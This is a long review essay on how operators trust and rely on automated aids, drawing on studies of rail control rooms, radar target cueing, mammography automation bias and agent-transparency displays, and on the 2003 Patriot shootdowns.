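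Rail maintenance is closer to sensor analysis. Sensors on the track and its equipment send readings to a control centre, where software raises an alarm if, for example, a reading passes a threshold. For *Modelling decision-making within rail maintenance control rooms*, Dadashi, Golightly and Sharples (2020) interviewed six technicians, two at each of three British centres, about recent faults they had found challenging. The technicians had worked on the railway for an average of 22 years and described about two dozen faults.

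The technicians handled a fault in four stages: noticing the alarm, deciding whether it was genuine, diagnosing the cause and choosing what to do. One fault involved points, the movable rails that switch a train from one track to another. A signaller in the same room told the technician that he had "lost detection", meaning the signalling system could no longer confirm the position of the points. The technician found that nobody could move them manually from the control room either, and accepted the fault as genuine. He then looked at the voltage and current readings and compared the case with earlier ones, taking the weather into account. This gave him some idea of what was wrong before he sent out a repair team.

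In the second stage, which the researchers call acceptance, the technician decides whether to rely on the alarm. In this case, he decided without needing to know anything about an algorithm, because he had a colleague's report and a test of the equipment. At the two centres with less monitoring equipment, technicians generally judged alarms by what they knew of the location and the equipment's history. In five of the cases, the technician was still unsure and ran a separate test to check whether the fault was real.

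This understanding differs from the kind Balfe and colleagues asked about. A technician may know that a certain junction causes trouble in frost without knowing how the software calculates a threshold. Hyperspectral analysts also have some knowledge like this about the area they are watching, but they can't ask someone to try moving the object.

One technician estimated that 90% of what the fault systems showed was false. He described an alarm for a fault that, in his experience, was always false at that location, and said he would still have to send a team to check. He relied on the alarm without trusting it, presumably because ignoring a real fault could be disastrous. Counting how often he acted on alarms would therefore overstate how much he trusted them.

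At the third centre, which had the most monitoring equipment, technicians trusted the system more when deciding whether a fault was genuine. Dadashi and colleagues suggest this may be because staff maintained the equipment more regularly and had recently updated the alarm thresholds. They also mention the sophistication of the fault-management systems and the operators' more strategic role. None of these reasons requires the technicians to have understood the software better. The comparison covers only two people at each centre, and the researchers did not record whether the more trusting technicians accepted more false alarms. Still, trust may plausibly have been higher because the system was more trustworthy.

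### Too much information can be as bad as too little

Dadashi, Wilson and colleagues (2016), in *Alarm handling for health monitoring*, spent 18 hours watching operators handle alarms in a London control room that supervises the railway's electricity supply. They saw only 22 alarms, half of which were expected because maintenance work had triggered them. They asked the operators whether each of the 11 unexpected alarms had come with too much information or too little. The operators said six had too much, such as the same facts repeated on several displays, and five had too little for a diagnosis.

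Alarms with too much information took twice as long to handle. When alarms had too little, operators used the main operational display about twice as much, looking for what was missing. One sentence in the results contradicts this second finding, but the averages and the discussion support it. The researchers suggest that operators are better at finding missing information than at sorting through a surplus. This is reasonable, but 11 alarms is a very small sample, and the alarms with too much information may have involved more complicated faults.

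Operators in both control-room studies used similar shortcuts. When there was too much information, they filtered it, sorted it into categories or queued alarms. When there was too little, they looked for a similar past case or stretched the evidence to fit one. For example, a technician who knew the day was icy attributed a points fault to the weather. In the electrical control room, operators also tried remedies that had worked in similar cases. *Human factors of future rail intelligent infrastructure* (Dadashi, 2012), the doctoral thesis behind this research, identifies too much or too little information as the main source of difficulty in both settings.

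These shortcuts are often sensible and hard to work without, but they fail when a new fault looks like an old one. An electrical operator who knows that engineers are working on a line expects alarms from it and usually doesn't check other sources. Operators told the researchers about unexpected faults that people had blamed on the engineering work. These faults would have caused major problems if nobody had noticed them in time. Because an operator in this position understands why alarms usually come from that line, she may dismiss an alarm caused by a new fault.

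Adding information about how the software works may make an alarm harder to handle for an operator with six or more screens. Dadashi and colleagues recommend fewer alarms and less duplicated information, but they also recommend letting operators explore the reasoning behind a warning, instead of showing them only red, amber or green. A system can do both by showing the reasoning only when the operator asks for it.

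### Alarms that predict faults are harder to check

Most alarms in these control rooms concerned something that had already happened. Railways are now adding systems that warn of failures before they occur, using the past and present condition of equipment, weather and traffic. For their framework, Dadashi and colleagues interviewed 20 railway staff about such systems between November 2009 and January 2010, before a working one existed. Managers expected better decisions, because software can analyse many measurements at once. Technicians and operators worried about being left out of the loop, and experienced staff would have to give up their traditional ways of diagnosing faults.

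The worry makes sense given how technicians decide whether to accept an alarm. If an alarm reports that a set of points has failed, someone can check by trying to move them. That test is little help when the alarm predicts a failure, because the points still work and no signaller has noticed anything wrong. The technician can examine the trend in the readings, but the software used largely the same evidence.

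Feedback also gets worse. Suppose software gives a set of points a 70% chance of failing within two weeks. If a team replaces the worn part, nobody finds out whether it would have failed. If the team does nothing and the points survive, the warning may still have been sound, because three in ten such warnings should end without a failure. To learn how reliable the warnings are, a technician would need records of many similar ones that nobody acted on, and a railway has good reasons not to collect those records. Inspecting equipment that turns out to be healthy also puts people at risk, because work beside the track is dangerous.

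Understanding the software therefore becomes more important as independent checks disappear. A technician who knows that a prediction relies on motor current, and that cold weather raises the current, has a reason to doubt some warnings. The international standard for such systems, ISO 13374, recommends that the screen show the earlier stages of analysis as well as the final advice. The interviews can't show whether this would work, because the interviewees were describing what they expected of a system none of them had used.

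### Other operators want explanations, but wanting them is weak evidence

Operators who track satellites say they want to see the reasons for a system's output. For *Building Trust in Human-Machine Teaming for Autonomous Space Sensing*, Fitzgerald, Morris and colleagues (2024) interviewed seven or eight people (the paper gives both figures) who test or might use MACHINA, a prototype that schedules a worldwide network of telescopes for the US military. The interviewees wanted to know which objectives lay behind a schedule and to preview how it would play out. They also wanted to keep the authority to set priorities, because they might know about a political event or a change in a commander's intentions that the software had no data on.

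Most of these requests concern planning, but one concerned the analysis of sensor data. An interviewee pointed out that the current system would mix up two objects if they changed places while no telescope was observing them, much as tracking software can swap two vehicles. Knowing the conditions in which a system fails, as this operator did, is the kind of understanding most likely to improve reliance.

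Fitzgerald and colleagues did not measure trust or reliance. They decided themselves which requests would support trust, using categories they adapted from research on trust between people. Some interviewees were also testing the system for its developers and may not resemble ordinary operators.

People may also misjudge how explanations affect them. *The Devil You Don't Know* (Hood, 2023), a monograph from the US National Intelligence University, reports experiments in which experienced professionals received AI advice with more or less explanation. They said they relied more on the advice when it came with more explanation, but their decisions showed that they did not. They were more accurate with more explanation, however, so it may have helped them choose when to follow the advice.

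Balfe and colleagues summarise a qualitative study by Lyons and colleagues, in which test pilots gave similar accounts of what affected their trust in a prototype collision-avoidance system for aircraft. The pilots' trust depended on the rate of false alarms, the system's performance, its transparency and how familiar they were with the manoeuvre it flew. Lyons and colleagues did not examine how far trust changed what the pilots did with the system.

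The most recent evidence is an online survey of seafarers and nautical students, *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (Jirak et al., 2026). Sixty-six people completed it, about half of them captains or officers of the watch. They looked at chart and radar-style images of two encounters between ships, one simple and one crowded, and described what they would do. They then saw the images again with advice from a "maritime assistant" and a picture that scored how much the ship's speed and rudder had contributed to the advice.

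The respondents found the assistant easy to understand, with an average agreement of 1.7 on a scale from 1 to 5 that its output was difficult to follow. Their trust was lukewarm. They tended to reject statements that it was deceptive or suspicious, but their median answer to favourable statements was a neutral 3. Trust did not differ significantly between the simple encounter and the crowded one. Most respondents disagreed that the assistant had changed what they intended to do.

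Respondents seem to have understood the assistant without trusting or relying on it much, but the survey wasn't designed to test whether understanding affects trust or reliance. Everyone answered the trust questions after seeing the explanation, so there is no comparison with people who did not see one. Jirak and colleagues also did not report whether respondents who understood the assistant better trusted it more. The assistant was never wrong, and respondents' own assessments generally matched the expected ones, so they had little reason to change their minds and no opportunity to follow bad advice. They also found a still picture easy to understand at home, which is different from understanding a system on a ship's bridge at night.

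In their comments, respondents worried that sensor data could be faulty and that junior officers would follow the assistant without learning to judge traffic themselves. Such officers might understand the assistant's explanations but still be unable to tell when its advice was wrong.

### Understanding accompanies trust, but the effect on reliance is unknown

Among British signallers, greater reported understanding was associated with more trust and fewer interventions, but no study here shows that understanding caused either. None of the workplace studies measured whether operators relied on the system appropriately, because none compared their decisions with the right answers across a set of cases.

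More understanding may not always mean more trust. The rail technicians who trusted their system most had better-maintained equipment, and the operator who knew how swapped satellites would fool the software had good reason to trust it less. If understanding makes trust more accurate, its average effect on trust across many systems could be close to zero, and testing only for higher trust would miss the benefit.

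Railway signalling would be a good setting for a better study. A railway could give extra training in how the automation makes decisions to half of its signalling centres, chosen at random, and train the rest a few months later. Researchers could test understanding by asking signallers to predict which route the system will set, which is harder to fake than agreeing with a statement. They could then replay each intervention in a simulator to see whether intervening reduced delays. If training made signallers intervene less often when the system was right and more often when it was wrong, this would show that understanding improves reliance.

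The same study would be much harder in sensor analysis, where it may take weeks to learn the right answer. Laboratory researchers avoid this problem by planting the errors themselves. Some have told one group of participants why the system errs and given another group no explanation.

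## When people cannot see why a system errs, do they reject it or follow it too readily?

People do both. In experiments with planted errors, they often reject a system after watching it make mistakes, and often follow it when they see its answer before forming their own. In the best-known experiments, psychologists working with the US Army asked students to search photographs for camouflaged soldiers.

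### A reason for the errors raised trust even in aids that didn't deserve it

Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, ran three studies at Cameron University in Oklahoma. Students judged whether slides of the terrain at Fort Sill, a nearby Army base, contained a soldier. An automated aid also indicated whether a soldier was present. The students initially expected the aid to be reliable, but after seeing it make errors they distrusted it, even when it was reliable.

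The researchers told some students that the software made errors because it looked for human-like shapes, which other things, such as the shading of a tree, sometimes have. Students who knew this trusted and relied on the software more, even when their trust was unwarranted.

The reason had this effect although a student could make little use of it. She couldn't learn from it how often the aid was wrong, and she could hardly check a briefly shown slide for a misleading shadow. Instead, it made the errors seem normal. A student who plainly sees a soldier that the aid has missed may conclude that software which fails on something so easy can't be any good. She no longer has to conclude this if she knows that the software works differently from her own eyes. Knowing this corrects a mistake if the aid is good, but it also removes a justified suspicion if the aid is bad.

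Later researchers sometimes cite the result more favourably. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, take it as evidence that feedback about a system's errors helps people avoid both over-reliance and under-reliance. But feedback can do this only if it helps people tell good output from bad, and a general explanation of why a system errs may not do that.

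Their own experiment concerns university course planning, but it confirms that a visible error can damage trust. A human adviser helped each of 157 participants choose courses, and in some conditions the adviser overlooked an invalid choice. The error was always corrected before the schedule was final, but participants still trusted the adviser less and were less willing to use that adviser again. When an AI assistant caught the error, their trust in the assistant did not increase.

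### People follow advice more readily when it comes first

*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), an earlier report from the Army group, compares experiments that used almost the same task but showed the advice at different times. Students saw about 200 slides for three-quarters of a second each, and about half contained a soldier.

In one experiment, students saw the aid's verdict before they answered. The researchers had told each student that the aid was accurate 60%, 75% or 90% of the time. Students erred on 27% of the slides where the aid was wrong and on 13% of those where it was right. The researchers concluded that students were more likely to err by relying on the aid than by ignoring it, however reliable it was.

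These are rates, and the actual numbers of mistakes can look quite different. An aid that is 90% accurate gives a right verdict on 180 out of 200 slides and a wrong one on 20. At the reported rates, a student would reject about 23 right verdicts and accept only about five wrong ones. These numbers are approximate because the researchers derived their error rates from confidence ratings instead of counting wrong answers. Students would also have got some of the slides in the 27% wrong without any advice.

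In the other experiments, students answered first and then saw the aid's answer. At the end, the researchers told some of them how many errors they and the aid had made. Each student then chose whether to be paid for their own answers or the aid's, at 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for every correct answer on ten randomly chosen slides. Among students who knew the aid had done far better than they had, 81% chose their own answers. Nearly a quarter of the students in one experiment justified the choice by saying they trusted the aid less than themselves.

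The Army group explains the contrast by "automation bias", the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka's term for letting a machine's answer replace one's own searching and thinking. This can't happen if the person has already answered. The explanation is plausible, but the experiments differ in more than the order of the advice. One measured answers to individual slides, while the others measured a single decision about payment. The wrong decision also cost students little money. If a student was right 80% of the time and the aid 90%, choosing herself cost her 50 cents on average, which she may have been willing to give up to be paid for her own work.

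Watching a system fail doesn't always change what people do, either. The 2001 report describes experiments by John Lee and Neville Moray in which participants ran a simulated orange-juice pasteurisation plant for two hours a day over three days. They could operate each part of the plant by hand or leave it to the automation, and one part failed periodically. Some participants preferred manual control and others automation, but few switched during a session, even after a failure. The signallers on British railways also differed widely in how much they used the same automation.

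### Radar analysts adjust to reliability without getting better at the task

Results from students who had a fraction of a second to look may not apply to analysts who can study an image. *Automatic Target Cueing and Operator Performance* (See, Davis and Kuperman, 1997) reports a test of twelve observers on radar images from a US Air Force trial. Every image contained a Scud missile launcher and two other vehicles, one of them a German truck similar to the launcher in size and number of axles. The observers had to find the launcher and rate their confidence. They saw 180 images with four boxes marking the software's suggestions and the same 180 without boxes.

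On average, the boxes made observers more confident, but not faster or more accurate. But observers did worse than with no help when all four boxes were false alarms, and did best when most of the boxes surrounded vehicles. They could not answer that an image contained no launcher, so the experiment provides little evidence about how readily people report a target in an empty scene.

See and colleagues also review older studies of how many false alarms users can tolerate. In a 1986 experiment, operators without software had a 67% chance of designating the right target in a radar image. Software that produced three false alarms per image gave them no advantage. Their chance rose to 90% with one false alarm per image and to 93% with none. In a 1991 study, observers rated the tactical value of 16 simulated recognition systems. None scored above about 60 out of 100, and the two that scored above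 50 found at least 70% of the targets with no more than one false alarm per image.

Setter and colleagues tested Israeli Air Force analysts who knew how reliable their software was. The analysts marked more objects when it was good and fewer when it was poor. At 50% reliability, the software's rectangles made almost no difference. The hit rate was 0.686 with them and 0.691 without, and the false-alarm rate was 0.233 with them and 0.236 without. Unlike the students who distrusted good aids, these experts changed their behaviour in the direction the software's reliability justified.

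The analysts still didn't use the poor software well. At 33% reliability, they could have ignored the rectangles and kept their unaided hit rate, but their hit rate fell. The researchers did not report results separately for objects inside and outside the rectangles. The analysts' distrust may have gone too far, leading them either to reject real targets because the software had marked them or to judge every object in the image more strictly.

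It is also unclear whether the poor software reduced their ability to tell targets from distractors (d′). The table lists a higher d′ with the 33% rectangles than without them, but gives the difference as negative. The changes in hits and false alarms suggest that d′ fell, although the researchers found no significant effect of reliability on the change in d′.

Setter and colleagues suggest that software give a confidence level for each object instead of one figure for the whole system. Analysts could then accept more of the likely targets without also accepting more of the unlikely ones. The experiment did not test this suggestion, which would work only if the confidence levels were accurate.

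### Experienced radiologists also follow wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a grade for each mammogram. Its first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
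|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even very experienced radiologists gave the wrong grade more often than the right one when the suggestion was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were significantly more likely than the others to follow a suggestion that was too high.

The same figures are also evidence of under-reliance. Anyone who accepted all of the last 40 suggestions would have been right on 28, or 70%. At the rates in the table, the inexperienced radiologists would be right on about 62% of the 40, the moderately experienced on 64% and the very experienced on 71%. The two less experienced groups would have done better by accepting every suggestion. They gave the wrong grade in about a fifth of the cases where the system suggested the right one, and they also accepted many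 of the wrong suggestions.

The fall in accuracy probably overstates the harm. As Diagnostic Imaging notes, the researchers did not compare these results with those of radiologists working without AI, so nobody knows how many of the 12 mammograms radiologists would have graded wrongly without it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds that the system was simulated and that the ten correct suggestions served to establish its credibility. The review therefore warns against applying the figures directly to practice.

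In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten readers from the British breast-screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases alone. Six weeks later, they read the same cases with a commercial AI system that marked suspicious regions and gave each a score out of 100. For the 14 cancers the system missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% without the system to 39% with it.

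In 14 healthy cases where the system had marked something, the readers' median specificity, the share they correctly cleared, rose from 21% to 39% with the AI, the opposite of what we would expect from automation bias. The scores may explain this, since a low score on a region that already looked suspicious could well have reassured the readers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a healthy woman's images with two marks that scored 35 and one that scored 10. Six of the ten readers had wanted to recall her when they read alone, but only two did with the AI.

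Alternatively, the readers may have become less willing to recall women unless the system strongly supported it. This would lower their sensitivity on the missed cancers and raise their specificity on the healthy cases, much as poor software made the radar analysts stricter. The reading with AI also always came second, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of the AI from the effect of reading the cases again.

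The researchers also tracked the readers' eyes. On the missed cancers, the readers fixed their gaze on 0.44 points per second with the AI and 0.47 without it. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Filippo Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, describes this drop as the reason the cancers were missed. The difference is about 6%, which seems small beside a fall of 32 percentage points in sensitivity. Readers could also look at a tumour for as long as before and decide it was harmless because the system had not marked it.

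In smaller experiments, novices were easier to mislead, but results differ on whether experts are immune. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for aneurysms, bulges in brain arteries. When the AI falsely reported one, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without the AI. For moderately experienced readers the number fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19. That is reassuring about experts, but each group seems to have had only three readers.

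AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a simulation in Milan in which six radiologists used an AI's grades without knowing that researchers had shifted 30% of the grades by one category. A research digest's entry for the study, *Evaluating cognitive biases in AI-assisted mammography interpretation*, reports automation bias in 36.1% of the altered cases when the advice came without explanations, with the least experienced radiologists most susceptible.

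Wrong advice can make people less accurate even after they have formed their own judgment. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025) recorded participants' readings of X-ray examinations before and after they saw an AI's output. Correct feedback raised their accuracy by 13.4 percentage points, and incorrect feedback lowered it by 4.8. For students, the gain was 13.0 points and the loss was 9.6.

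If those effects stayed the same whatever the AI's error rate, the feedback would help participants overall as long as it was right more than about 26% of the time, and students if it was right more than about 42% of the time. Most useful systems would easily exceed both rates. AI can therefore mislead readers in one experiment and improve their results in another. The system got nearly half of Taib and colleagues' cases wrong, which is useful for studying errors but far from normal use. The Radiological Society of North America reported in a 2025 press release that AI support made radiologists more accurate at detecting breast cancer on screening mammograms. That study also used eye tracking, and the release says the AI helped radiologists give more attention to suspicious areas.

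### Doubting an alarm can be good sense

All these experiments had a far higher proportion of targets than operators usually see. About half of the Army group's slides contained a soldier, and 40 of Taib and colleagues' 60 cases were cancers. In real surveillance or screening, targets are rare, so an alarm from the same system is more likely to be false.

Suppose one scene in 1,000 contains a target. The software raises an alarm in 95% of the scenes with a target (its hit rate) and 5% of the scenes without one (its false-alarm rate). The table shows the expected results for 100,000 scenes.

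| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| No target | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| Total | 5,090 | 94,910 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms (1.9%) are real. The software classifies 95% of scenes correctly, yet an operator who assumes that any given alarm is false will be right 98% of the time. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1%. If half of the scenes contained targets, as on the Army slides, 95% of the same software's alarms would be real, and it would be a serious mistake to doubt them as much.

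An operator who doubts an alarm may still have reason to check it. The alarm is useful because it has raised the chance of a target from 0.1% to 1.9%. Checking is worthwhile if missing a target would be more than about 54 times as bad as using the resources needed for a check. A second look at an image probably meets that condition, but sending an aircraft may not. The rail technician who expected an alarm to be false but still sent out a team reasoned in much the same way.

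When the software marks nothing in a scene, the chance that the scene contains a target is only about one in 19,000. Relying on the software is therefore reasonable for almost every unmarked scene, which makes the few misses hard to catch. An operator would have to search nearly 95,000 unmarked scenes carefully to find five targets. Her reliance becomes a problem if the software's misses follow a pattern she could learn, such as vehicles under trees, and she doesn't check those scenes more closely.

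The distinction is relevant to ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial that used AI as an independent third reader of mammograms from about 55,000 women. According to DOTmed, a trade outlet for medical equipment, clinicians recalled 4.6% of the women flagged only by the AI, 14.2% of those flagged only by one radiologist, and 57.2% of those flagged by both radiologists.

A recall rate of 4.6% doesn't by itself show distrust, because most women in screening don't have cancer and the clinicians could examine the images before deciding. The comparison with the radiologists' flags is stronger evidence, because DOTmed reports that the AI identified cancer at a higher rate, so its flags arguably deserved at least as much attention. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports a concern from the trial that radiologists agreed too much with the AI's wrong flags and too little with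 its correct ones. The rarity of cancer among screened women would explain caution towards all the flags, but not this pattern.

### The Patriot crews had about a minute and little other information

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, people died because operators followed wrong output from the Patriot, an American air-defence system. Its radar tracks objects in the air, and its software classifies them, for example as aircraft or missiles. On the night of 22–23 March, a US Patriot crew in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to its base and killed both airmen. On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, after the system misclassified the aircraft as a ballistic missile.

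In findings published in 2004, a UK Ministry of Defence board of inquiry said the software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, because the aircraft's flight path met the programmed criteria. The board judged these criteria, which covered many anti-radiation missiles from around the world, much broader than the threat from Iraq required. The system's crew saw a symbol on their display for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They had about one minute to decide whether to fire, and they fired in self-defence.

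Two safeguards had already failed. Military aircraft carry a transponder that answers an electronic "friend or foe" challenge. The Patriot challenged the Tornado and received no answer. The board thought the transponder had probably lost power without the airmen knowing. The battery could check only one of the two kinds of reply in use, because it lacked the codes for the other. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew had no direct access to the wider air traffic data that other units could see.

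The crew had completed their training, but the board found that it focused on recognising generic threats rather than on threats specific to Iraq or on spotting false alarms. The army had taught Patriot crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, which partly explains their over-reliance. Those habits suited the attack that the system's designers had in mind, in which many missiles arrive at once and hesitation is fatal.

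In the 2003 Iraq war, by contrast, friendly aircraft far outnumbered missiles. A 2005 report on the Patriot's performance by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition flights, while Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles. The board pointed out that with so many friendly aircraft passing so many radars, even a very unlikely failure could lead to a shootdown. This is the base-rate problem again, but here a false alarm could kill a friendly aircrew. If only one flight in 1,000 had a silent transponder, about 41 friendly flights would have sent no reply when challenged.

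Better understanding of the software might have saved the Tornado. The British board concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. A crew who knew how broad the criteria were, and that a classification could change within seconds, would have had a reason to wait. But they would also have known that a real anti-radiation missile could kill them while they waited, and understanding the software would not have let them determine whether they faced a missile or an aircraft.

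A transponder reply would have prevented the launch, whatever the crew understood about the software, and a link to other units might have prevented it too. The missing identification signals and the battery's isolation therefore explain more of the outcome than poor understanding does. Time pressure and doctrine then led the crew to fire on a doubtful classification. Poor understanding contributed mainly because nobody had taught the crew when the classification was likely to be wrong, so they had little basis for deciding when not to follow the rule of trusting it.

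The Defense Science Board reached a similar view of the Patriot's overall record. It criticised the identification equipment, the poor sharing of information between units and the largely automatic operation, in which crews had learned to trust the software. It recommended giving operators more control, which it recognised would require changes to the software, displays and training. Without those changes, a crew with more control would still have a minute to overrule a missile symbol and almost no information to base the decision on.

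## Do displays that show the system's reasoning improve reliance?

The Patriot crew who shot down the Tornado saw a missile symbol, but the screen didn't show why the software had chosen it. A common proposal is to display the software's reasons too. In the experiments closest to sensor analysis, displays with reasons usually made people more accurate, mostly because they accepted more of the correct advice. There is much less evidence that these displays help people reject wrong advice, which is what the Patriot crew needed to do.

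### The best-known model has three levels

Several of the experiments use the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which Jessie Chen of the US Army Research Laboratory and her colleagues published in 2014. An "agent" here is software that recommends or takes actions. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence research organisation, traces the model to Endsley's theory of situation awareness. In that theory, a person aware of a situation perceives what is there, understands what it means and can project what will happen next. Chen and colleagues turned these steps into three levels of information about the software: what it is doing, why, and what it predicts.

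Suppose a ship's radar detects an unidentified contact 18 nautical miles away, closing on the ship at 30 knots. The software recommends treating it as suspect. A display that follows the model might show this:

| Level | Question | Information about the contact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What is the software doing? | It is identifying the contact and recommends "suspect". It has checked the radar track and a camera image, but has no radio signals to check. |
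| 2 | Why? | The contact is faster than the fishing boats usual in this area, and the image shows no fishing gear. |
| 3 | What does the software predict? | If nothing changes, the contact will be 3 nautical miles from the ship in 30 minutes. |

With Level 1 alone, the operator can only accept or reject the recommendation. Level 2 adds claims she can check. For example, if the contact's own broadcasts identify it as a fast ferry, its speed is no longer suspicious. Level 3 adds a prediction she can test by waiting. If the contact turns into a shipping lane after five minutes, she can see that the prediction was wrong while the contact is still far away.

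The third level also covers the software's limitations, such as how often it has been wrong, although some later researchers treat uncertainty as a separate item.

### Fighter pilots classified targets more accurately but took longer

In *Agent Transparency for Intelligent Target Identification in the Maritime Domain*, Chan (2017) reviews a 2014 experiment in which Helldin and colleagues asked fighter pilots to classify targets using three displays. The first gave written information about the object and no automated help. The second added a class suggested by the software. The third also graphed the sensor values alongside past values for comparison.

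With the third display, the pilots classified the most targets correctly and trusted the system most. They also reported a slightly higher workload and were no more confident in their decisions. Chan describes the extra time as a drawback of transparency, but the pilots were slower with either form of help than with none, so some of the delay may have come from having a suggestion to consider at all. The pilots expected to become faster with more training.

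The third display contained much more information than the others, as Helldin and colleagues acknowledged. The pilots may have done better because they could classify the target themselves from the sensor values. That would be a good reason to show the values, but it wouldn't mean that the pilots understood the software better. The total number of correct classifications also combines accepting correct suggestions with rejecting wrong ones, so it can't show whether the pilots got better at both.

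### Reasons helped people accept good advice but not reject bad advice

Chan's own experiment, which separates the two, had 27 civilian staff at the Australian defence research organisation identify contacts at sea as friendly, neutral or suspect. Most had been to university and could program, but they had little or no experience of identifying ships.

Half of the screen showed the ship's radar. One panel listed what a selected contact had broadcast about itself, such as its name, type and top speed. Another showed a recommendation from a software agent, which used the camera, radar and electronic sensor on an uncrewed aircraft.

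At Level 1, the agent's panel showed its recommendation and a colour for each of three attributes: the contact's appearance, its speed and course, and its electronic signals. Red meant a possible threat, green meant no threat and yellow meant no information. Level 2 added a written reason for each attribute, and Level 3 added a written prediction. Every participant used all three displays, in varying order, and identified 20 scored contacts with each.

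The agent was right about 14 of the 20 contacts. It always analysed its own sensor data accurately, but it got the other six wrong because it lacked the ship's radar data and the contacts' broadcasts, which the participants could see.

| | Level 1 | Levels 1 and 2 | Levels 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations accepted | 83.9% | 93.7% | 97.6% |
| Wrong recommendations replaced with the right answer | 82.7% | 75.9% | 81.5% |
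| Time to accept a correct recommendation | 24.8 s | 24.0 s | 27.4 s |
| Time to replace a wrong recommendation with the right answer | 25.6 s | 33.1 s | 33.0 s |
| Trust in the agent's analysis (1 to 7) | 4.76 | 4.98 | 5.22 |
| Trust in the agent's decisions (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 4.41 | 4.53 |

Participants accepted more correct recommendations with each added level, but they didn't correct significantly more of the wrong ones. Correcting a wrong one took them about seven seconds longer if the display included reasons. Their overall workload ratings did not differ significantly between displays. Their trust in the agent's analysis rose. Their trust in its decisions rose less, and that rise could easily be due to chance.

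These rates give an average of 16.7 correct answers out of 20 with Level 1, 17.7 with Levels 1 and 2, and 18.6 with all three. Someone who accepted every recommendation would have got 14, so participants did better than the agent with every display. But all of the improvement from adding information came on the 14 contacts the agent got right, so the extra information reduced under-reliance and left over-reliance about the same.

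Chan also calculated how well participants told correct recommendations from wrong ones (d′) and how readily they accepted any recommendation. Adding reasons made participants readier to accept recommendations without significantly improving d′. Adding predictions then raised d′ from 2.23 to 2.66, while readiness to accept stayed the same.

That difference would matter a great deal to designers, but confirming it would take a larger experiment. Each participant saw only six wrong recommendations per display, so a single answer changed their score on those recommendations by 17 percentage points. The experiment could easily have missed a moderate increase or decrease in how often people rejected bad advice. Chan also made several comparisons without correcting for their number.

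The agent's reasons did little to help participants catch its errors, perhaps because the reasons could be true even when the conclusion was wrong. Suppose the agent calls a contact suspect because the contact is fast, has no fishing gear and is heading for the ship. All three statements are true, but the contact's broadcast identifies it as a rescue boat. Studying the agent's reasoning would not reveal the mistake. The participant would have to look at another part of the screen, and a list of true statements would give her little encouragement to do so.

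Chan suggests that people who have read the agent's reasons may feel they need a stronger argument to reject its recommendation. The extra seven seconds are consistent with this, but nobody recorded how the participants made their decisions.

### People choosing between two plans did reject more bad advice

*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado et al., 2016) reported a more favourable result with a planning task. Participants directed several uncrewed vehicles, and for each mission an agent offered a preferred Plan A and an alternative Plan B. Plan B was better about a third of the time, because the agent lacked information such as a change in the commander's intent.

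The simplest display showed only the plans. The next added the agent's reasons, such as how speed, coverage and the vehicles' capabilities had affected the choice of Plan A. These reasons appeared in text and in a wheel-shaped diagram whose wedges varied in size and colour. The fullest display also showed what the agent was uncertain about, for example how fog would affect a vehicle's speed.

According to Bhaskara, participants correctly followed the agent 87% of the time when they saw its reasons, an increase of 11% over the simplest display. Adding uncertainty information to the display raised this to 89%, which was not a significant improvement. Chan reports that participants also became better at rejecting wrong recommendations, and that their workload and response times did not increase.

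The trust results are harder to interpret. Bhaskara says that trust rose only when the display included uncertainty. Chan adds that participants came to trust the agent's decisions more, but not its analysis. Chan's own experiment had the opposite result, although both experiments used versions of the same questionnaire.

The tasks may explain the difference in how often people rejected bad advice. Participants in the planning experiment couldn't alter the plans or reject both, so anyone who doubted Plan A could choose the other plan. Chan's participants had to work out the right identity from the radar and the broadcasts. Sensor analysts are usually in a worse position than either group, because their screens often leave out the second-best match and they may have no independent data.

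Stowers and colleagues continued this research with a new display, which Chan also describes. One version showed only the agent's reasons, a second added predictions, and a third added both predictions and uncertainty. Participants made more correct decisions with the third version and did not report a higher workload. However, they took longer than with the reasons alone, and they found the display easier to use without the uncertainty.

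### More information does not always add to the benefit

Bhaskara identified five research projects by 2017 that had varied an agent's transparency. In general, people performed better when they saw the agent's reasons, and their workload and response times did not increase. Adding further information had mixed results.

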